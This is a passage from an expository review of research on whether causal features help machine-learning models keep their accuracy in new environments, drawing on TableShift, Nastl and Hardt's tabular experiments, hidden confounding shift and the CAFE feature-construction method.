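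On the coloured digits, the method outperformed those with a fixed constraint, and it had the best accuracy on three DomainBed datasets. But a good score on the coloured digits does not show that it found the right structure, because shape satisfies all three constraints there. Better evidence is that it recovered the known structure of simulated and partly simulated data. The proof that it will recover the structure requires environments that differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X). The method therefore needs more varied data instead of prior knowledge of the structure.

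IRM also needs varied environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests it on text classifiers, using training environments that the researchers built by varying the strength of each shortcut. Developers with ordinary data have to rely on their environments happening to differ in the way IRM needs.

For data in columns, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, avoid testing every feature set. They train a generative model to propose plausible sets and score each one by

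average error + λ × variance of the error between environments

The researchers report better accuracy under distribution shift than several common selection methods. However, they calculate the errors with a separate predictor for each environment, so the variance of those errors can miss a reversed relationship. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in another, each predictor would learn its own rule and be right 90% of the time. The variance would then be zero, which would make colour look perfectly stable. They also guide the search with scores from invariant causal prediction, which can detect the reversal because it compares P(Y | X) directly across environments.

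## Whether causal features transfer better in real tabular data

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the coloured digits so that shape would stay reliable and colour's correlation with the label would reverse. Real data aren't designed this way, so only experiments can show whether causal features transfer better in them. Most of the evidence comes from tables in which each row is a person and each column is a named feature, because people can judge whether a feature such as education affects income but can't make a similar judgement about a single pixel in an image.

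*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a new environment for testing. It includes only tasks where a well-tuned standard model showed a statistically significant drop in accuracy in the new environment. The table shows six of the 15 tasks.

| Outcome | What differs in the new environment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
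|---|---|---|
| A student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| An intensive care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| A person has a diabetes diagnosis | Race | −4.5 |
| A person voted in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

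None of the 19 kinds of model compared, including IRM, eliminated the losses. The methods designed for new environments narrowed them mainly by doing worse in the training environments. Losses also tended to be larger where the outcome's frequency changed more (a correlation of 0.71). Part of this correlation doesn't depend on which features a model uses. If 90% of borrowers repay in the training data and 70% repay elsewhere, a model that predicts repayment for everyone loses 20 percentage points of accuracy.

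### Sorting features into causes and effects

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) took 14 of these tasks and added two, on poverty and the use of medical care. It compared models that used every available feature with models that used only causes of the outcome. To sort the features, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner.

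| Feature set | Criterion | Examples for diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Sex, education, marital status, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | All the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if it may also affect them | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol |
| Anticausal | The outcome almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke |

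The strict criterion excludes effects of the outcome, but it also excludes many likely causes. For income, only age, gender, race and place of birth passed. Education and occupation failed because people with more money can pay for college or choose their work more freely. For death in hospital, five of 7,491 features passed.

### All features did best in all 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for their main results, using decision trees, several kinds of neural network and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each kind of model on held-out data from the training environments. In every task, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, and models with the arguably causal features were more accurate than those with the strictly causal ones.

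These rankings hold "up to error bars", so no causal set was significantly more accurate than the full set, but the full set's lead was not always significant. The size of that lead varied greatly, as the approximate ranges below show. Each range covers the three nested feature sets and a constant guess, which uses no features.

| Outcome | New environment | Number of features (causal, arguably causal, all) | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in new environment |
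|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 4, 15, 23 | 70–80% | 60–80% |
| Death in hospital | Patients on Medicare | 5, 1,445, 7,491 | 90–96% | 87–89% |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 11, 21, 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 4, 17, 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |

For diabetes, the choice of features changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It changed accuracy far more for income, but that comparison left education and occupation out of one model, so it mostly shows that those two features predict income.

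More surprisingly, in seven of the 16 tasks, models using the full set of features lost significantly less accuracy between environments than models using only the causal set. Models restricted to stable features should lose less, even if they start with lower accuracy. The causal model lost less only in predicting death in hospital, where it predicted that everyone would survive.

This measure is a poor test of stability when a model has learned almost nothing. In seven tasks, models with only causal features predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone, so their accuracy rose and fell with how common that outcome was. On the diabetes task, always guessing the same outcome lost between four and five points of accuracy. The arguably causal set is a better test because it predicts well, and in 15 tasks its accuracy drop was indistinguishable from that of the full set. This is still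 evidence against an advantage for causal features, though it is weaker than the headline result suggests.

The researchers also found unexpected results for anticausal features, which they identified in five tasks. By themselves, these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. A feature that is useless by itself can help when combined with others, as when a blood pressure reading means different things at different ages.

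On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four similar methods that look for stable features automatically never beat standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks, which fits its conservative results on the coloured digits. Another algorithm that searches for causes listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, although unemployment reduces the number of weeks worked.

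### Checks for misclassified features

Some of these judgements were probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to test whether mistakes could explain the result. Their conclusions held when they removed each causal feature in turn, and when they added each excluded feature in turn to the arguably causal set. The conclusions also held when they tried 500 random feature sets per task and repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight however common they are.

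These checks cover single mistakes better than combinations of mistakes. The 25 diabetes features form more than 33 million possible sets, so 500 random draws could easily miss a rare set that transfers well.

The one exception was the task of predicting students' answers. Several smaller feature sets beat the full set at new schools, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. One possible reason is that schools differ in which skills they teach well. If the training schools had just taught rounding, a model would learn that rounding questions are easy, which would be wrong at a school that had not reached the topic. The skill would then be a cause with an unstable mechanism, because P(correct answer | skill) would vary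 between schools.

### What the theory had promised

The result contradicts a common expectation, that choosing causes is a good way to make a model accurate in new places. It does not contradict the theorem behind that expectation. If the features include every direct cause of the outcome, and the outcome's own mechanism stays the same, then a model of that mechanism satisfies

error in the new environment ≤ lowest worst-case error that any model can achieve

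where the worst case is over all interventions on the features, however large. The theorem limits how badly the causal model can do. It does not say that the causal model will be the most accurate in the environments that researchers happen to test.

Suppose half of the households in every state are poor, and a model that uses only education classifies 70% of households correctly in each state. Poor households can enrol in a food programme, and in the training state, enrolment predicts poverty better than education does. A model trained there on both features therefore relies on enrolment whenever the two disagree.

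| State | Poor households enrolled | Other households enrolled | Accuracy with education only | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Mild shift | 75% | 15% | 70% | 80% |
| Severe shift | 40% | 30% | 70% | 55% |

If nine of ten new states resemble the mild one and the tenth resembles the severe one, the model with both features averages 77.5% and the education model averages 70%. The education model's worst result is also 70%, compared with 55% for the model with both features. The model with both features will therefore score higher on a benchmark that samples mostly mild shifts. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations, where causal features performed better only after a strong shift.

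But mild shifts cannot be the whole explanation, because the real causal models lost accuracy under shift, while the education model in the example loses none. Some of that loss may come from changes in how common the outcome is or how hard the cases are, since both can change accuracy even when P(Y | X) stays the same. The rest of the loss suggests that one of the theorem's conditions failed.

Both conditions are hard to meet. No survey records every cause of a person's income, and the effect of a cause can differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real benchmark data on which those methods succeed. They name two promising candidates, the pneumonia records and the Boston hospital's change of software in 2008. In both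 cases, people can say which mechanism would change and why.

### Which features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined income, public health insurance and voting, the tasks in which the full set had the largest lead. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each feature's relationship to the outcome changed between environments. Many of the largest changes were in features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race for income, while many non-causal features had relationships that barely changed. The full set therefore included stable features that the causal set lacked.

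Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome, but neither need be true. The plots give a separate value for each feature, and the relationship between one cause and the outcome can change simply because another cause does. If people born in a given state are better educated in New England than elsewhere, P(income | place of birth) will differ there, even if education and birthplace affect income the same way everywhere. Judging the causal features fairly would require measuring the change in P(Y | all causal features).

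The reply also gives developers little help in advance, because it relies on results from the new environment to identify the stable features, and developers do not have those results yet. If many stable features are not causes, sorting features by cause is also a poor way to find the stable ones, which is close to Nastl and Hardt's conclusion.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome as

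y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all features did better. When s became −1, reversing the relationship between r and y, the model with x alone did better. Suppose there is one feature r, with b = 1, and that x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. The full model's squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)², and the causal model's is 1 + s². The causal model wins once s falls below one half, and at s = −1 the errors are 5 and 2.

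However, the equation doesn't show that r is non-causal. r enters the formula for y just as x does, so it could equally be a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation shows the danger of relying on an unstable relationship, whether r is a cause or an effect of y. It is easier to accept their point that a cause recorded with a lot of random error may predict worse than a well-measured effect.

### Hidden common causes that shift

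Another explanation is that the environments differ in something nobody recorded. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) studies a hidden variable U that affects both the features and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. The paper calls this hidden confounding shift. It can make even genuine causes unstable predictors. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome may then help prediction because it carries information about U.

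Suppose 60% of low-income households receive food stamps in places with a depressed economy, compared with 20% elsewhere. Half of the low-income households in the training state live in depressed places, and 90% of those in a second state do. The data include income but not local economic conditions. A model trained in the first state predicts a 40% chance of receiving food stamps for every low-income household, but the true rate in the second state is 56%.

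Now suppose we add a feature, vacant homes nearby, that does not affect whether a household gets food stamps. In this example, 90% of households in depressed places have vacant homes nearby, compared with 10% of households elsewhere.

| Low-income households | Share in second state | Model's prediction | True rate in second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant homes nearby | 82% | 56% | 60% |
| No vacant homes nearby | 18% | 24% | 40% |

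The average gap between prediction and truth falls from 16 percentage points to about 6. The new feature makes the set as a whole more stable, although it is not perfectly stable itself because the meaning of "no vacant homes" changes a great deal. Leaving it out because it isn't a cause would make the predictions worse.

Reddy and colleagues also give a theorem about what a model should learn under such shifts. The theorem uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In it, Ŷ is the model's prediction, φ(X) is the set of features the model computes from the inputs, and E is the environment.

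I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right measures how informative the computed features are within each environment, and the second measures the information the prediction does not use. They conclude from this that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of searching for one that holds everywhere.

For features that cause the outcome, the proof assumes, without justification, that P(Y) varies between environments at least as much as P(Y | X) does. But a hidden variable can raise the outcome directly while lowering it by the same amount through X. The outcome is then equally common in every environment, even though P(Y | X) changes. The formula therefore does not always hold under hidden confounding, but the simpler point about informative features does not depend on the formula.

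Their experiments used eight of the TableShift tasks and Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The table shows average accuracy in the new environments.

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (trained for the worst environment) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
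| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, many of which probably are causes. Adding the remaining features raised XGBoost's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the neural network and Group DRO. Reddy and colleagues take the results as support for adding informative non-causal features, but the results are better evidence against a very strict definition of a cause than for using features with no causal link to the outcome.

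The evidence that hidden confounding is responsible is indirect. The researchers found that P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all changed between environments, but a change in the outcome's own mechanism, together with a new mix of people, could cause the same changes. They also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest hidden confounders. Their estimates of the change in P(Y | X) cannot be correct as reported, because mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit and seven of their eight values are about 2.

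*When Shifts Happen*, presented by the same group (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) at a 2026 conference, uses hidden confounding to explain why standard training also rivals methods such as IRM. In one comparison, a standard neural network was 80.9% accurate in new environments and IRM was 65.5%. IRM's accuracy dropped only slightly in the new environments, and its main problem was that it predicted poorly even in the training environments, where it was 67.7% accurate.

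### When relationships change between places

This dispute depends partly on how often P(Y | X) changes. Nastl and Hardt suggest that one reason the full feature set might do best is that environments may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, with each kind having the same outcomes everywhere. If so, the most accurate rule in one environment is also the most accurate in the others, and developers should use every feature and fit the best model they can.

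That condition often fails when the loss of accuracy is large. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined census, taxi and traffic accident data. They found 169 pairs of environments where a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy from one to the other, and divided each loss using the method of Cai and colleagues. Changes in P(Y | X) accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs.

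| Prediction and change of environment | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from changed P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by resampling people of different ages within one state, because they found few natural examples in which the mix of people was the main problem.

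Their results also qualify a finding from TableShift. Gardner and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the training and new environments, and suggested that improving accuracy in training would usually improve it in the new environment too. But that correlation pools 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others in both environments. Within a single task, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico, compared with 84% for the artificial age shift. Accuracy in training is therefore a much better guide to accuracy in a new environment when the mix of people changes than when P(Y | X) does.

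Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables, and one experiment supports this. When they added English proficiency to the income model's features, its accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 81.8% in California, but from 71.4% to 79.7% in Puerto Rico. A developer who judged features by their value in the California training data would have discarded this one, even though it closed most of the accuracy gap between the two places.

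It is less clear why the feature helped. Nastl and Hardt classify English ability as arguably causal, because it opens up better-paid jobs. But most people in Puerto Rico work in Spanish, so poor English may hold them back less than it does in California. The feature may instead have helped as the vacant homes did, by identifying people who live in a poorer economy. Either explanation supports collecting more features rather than restricting a model to known causes.

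### Causal guidance without a causal restriction

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a result more favourable to causal methods. Its system builds new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying weekly hours by weeks worked. It first estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the original features into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then searches for useful combinations, with a reward for better predictions that is larger when the combinations use likely causes. The search can still use any feature, and it can ignore the graph when that improves predictions.

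The table compares CAFE with the original features and with GRFG, a similar search without causal guidance. It gives F1 scores on census data, first in the training environment and then in the new one. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| Prediction and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
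| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE scored highest in all three new environments, where GRFG did worse than the original features. Building features purely for training accuracy can evidently make a model more fragile.

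These results do not overturn those of Nastl and Hardt, because the two experiments tested different things. Nastl and Hardt asked people to identify causes and then deleted all other features. Malarkkan and colleagues added new features, used the graph only as a hint, and deleted nothing on causal grounds before the search. They did not test a model restricted to causes, so their experiment cannot show whether such a model would have done well.

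The comparison with the original features was also less demanding, because Malarkkan and colleagues used XGBoost with its default settings, while Nastl and Hardt tuned every model. The training data differed too. In TableShift's regional income task, a tuned model lost only 1.3 points of accuracy, perhaps partly because it was trained on most of the country instead of California alone. The census results cover only three shifts and have no margins of error.

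Some of CAFE's advantage may come from dividing the features into groups, which makes the search easier whatever the groups mean. To test this, the researchers replaced the causal groups with random ones of the same size. The causal groups did 5% to 12% better than the random ones, and groups based on correlation did 2% to 6% better. The causal graph seems to add useful information, but the reported gains do not separate performance in new environments from that in familiar ones.

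Two further tests match the theorem's conditions. In data with a known causal graph, CAFE's lead over GRFG was 4.3% after the researchers removed one direct cause of the outcome and 1.2% after they removed three. When they altered the outcome's mechanism instead, CAFE still led after small and moderate changes but had no lead after the largest. A fairer comparison with Nastl and Hardt would test CAFE on the TableShift tasks against tuned models that use all the original features, and would include a version of the search with random groups.
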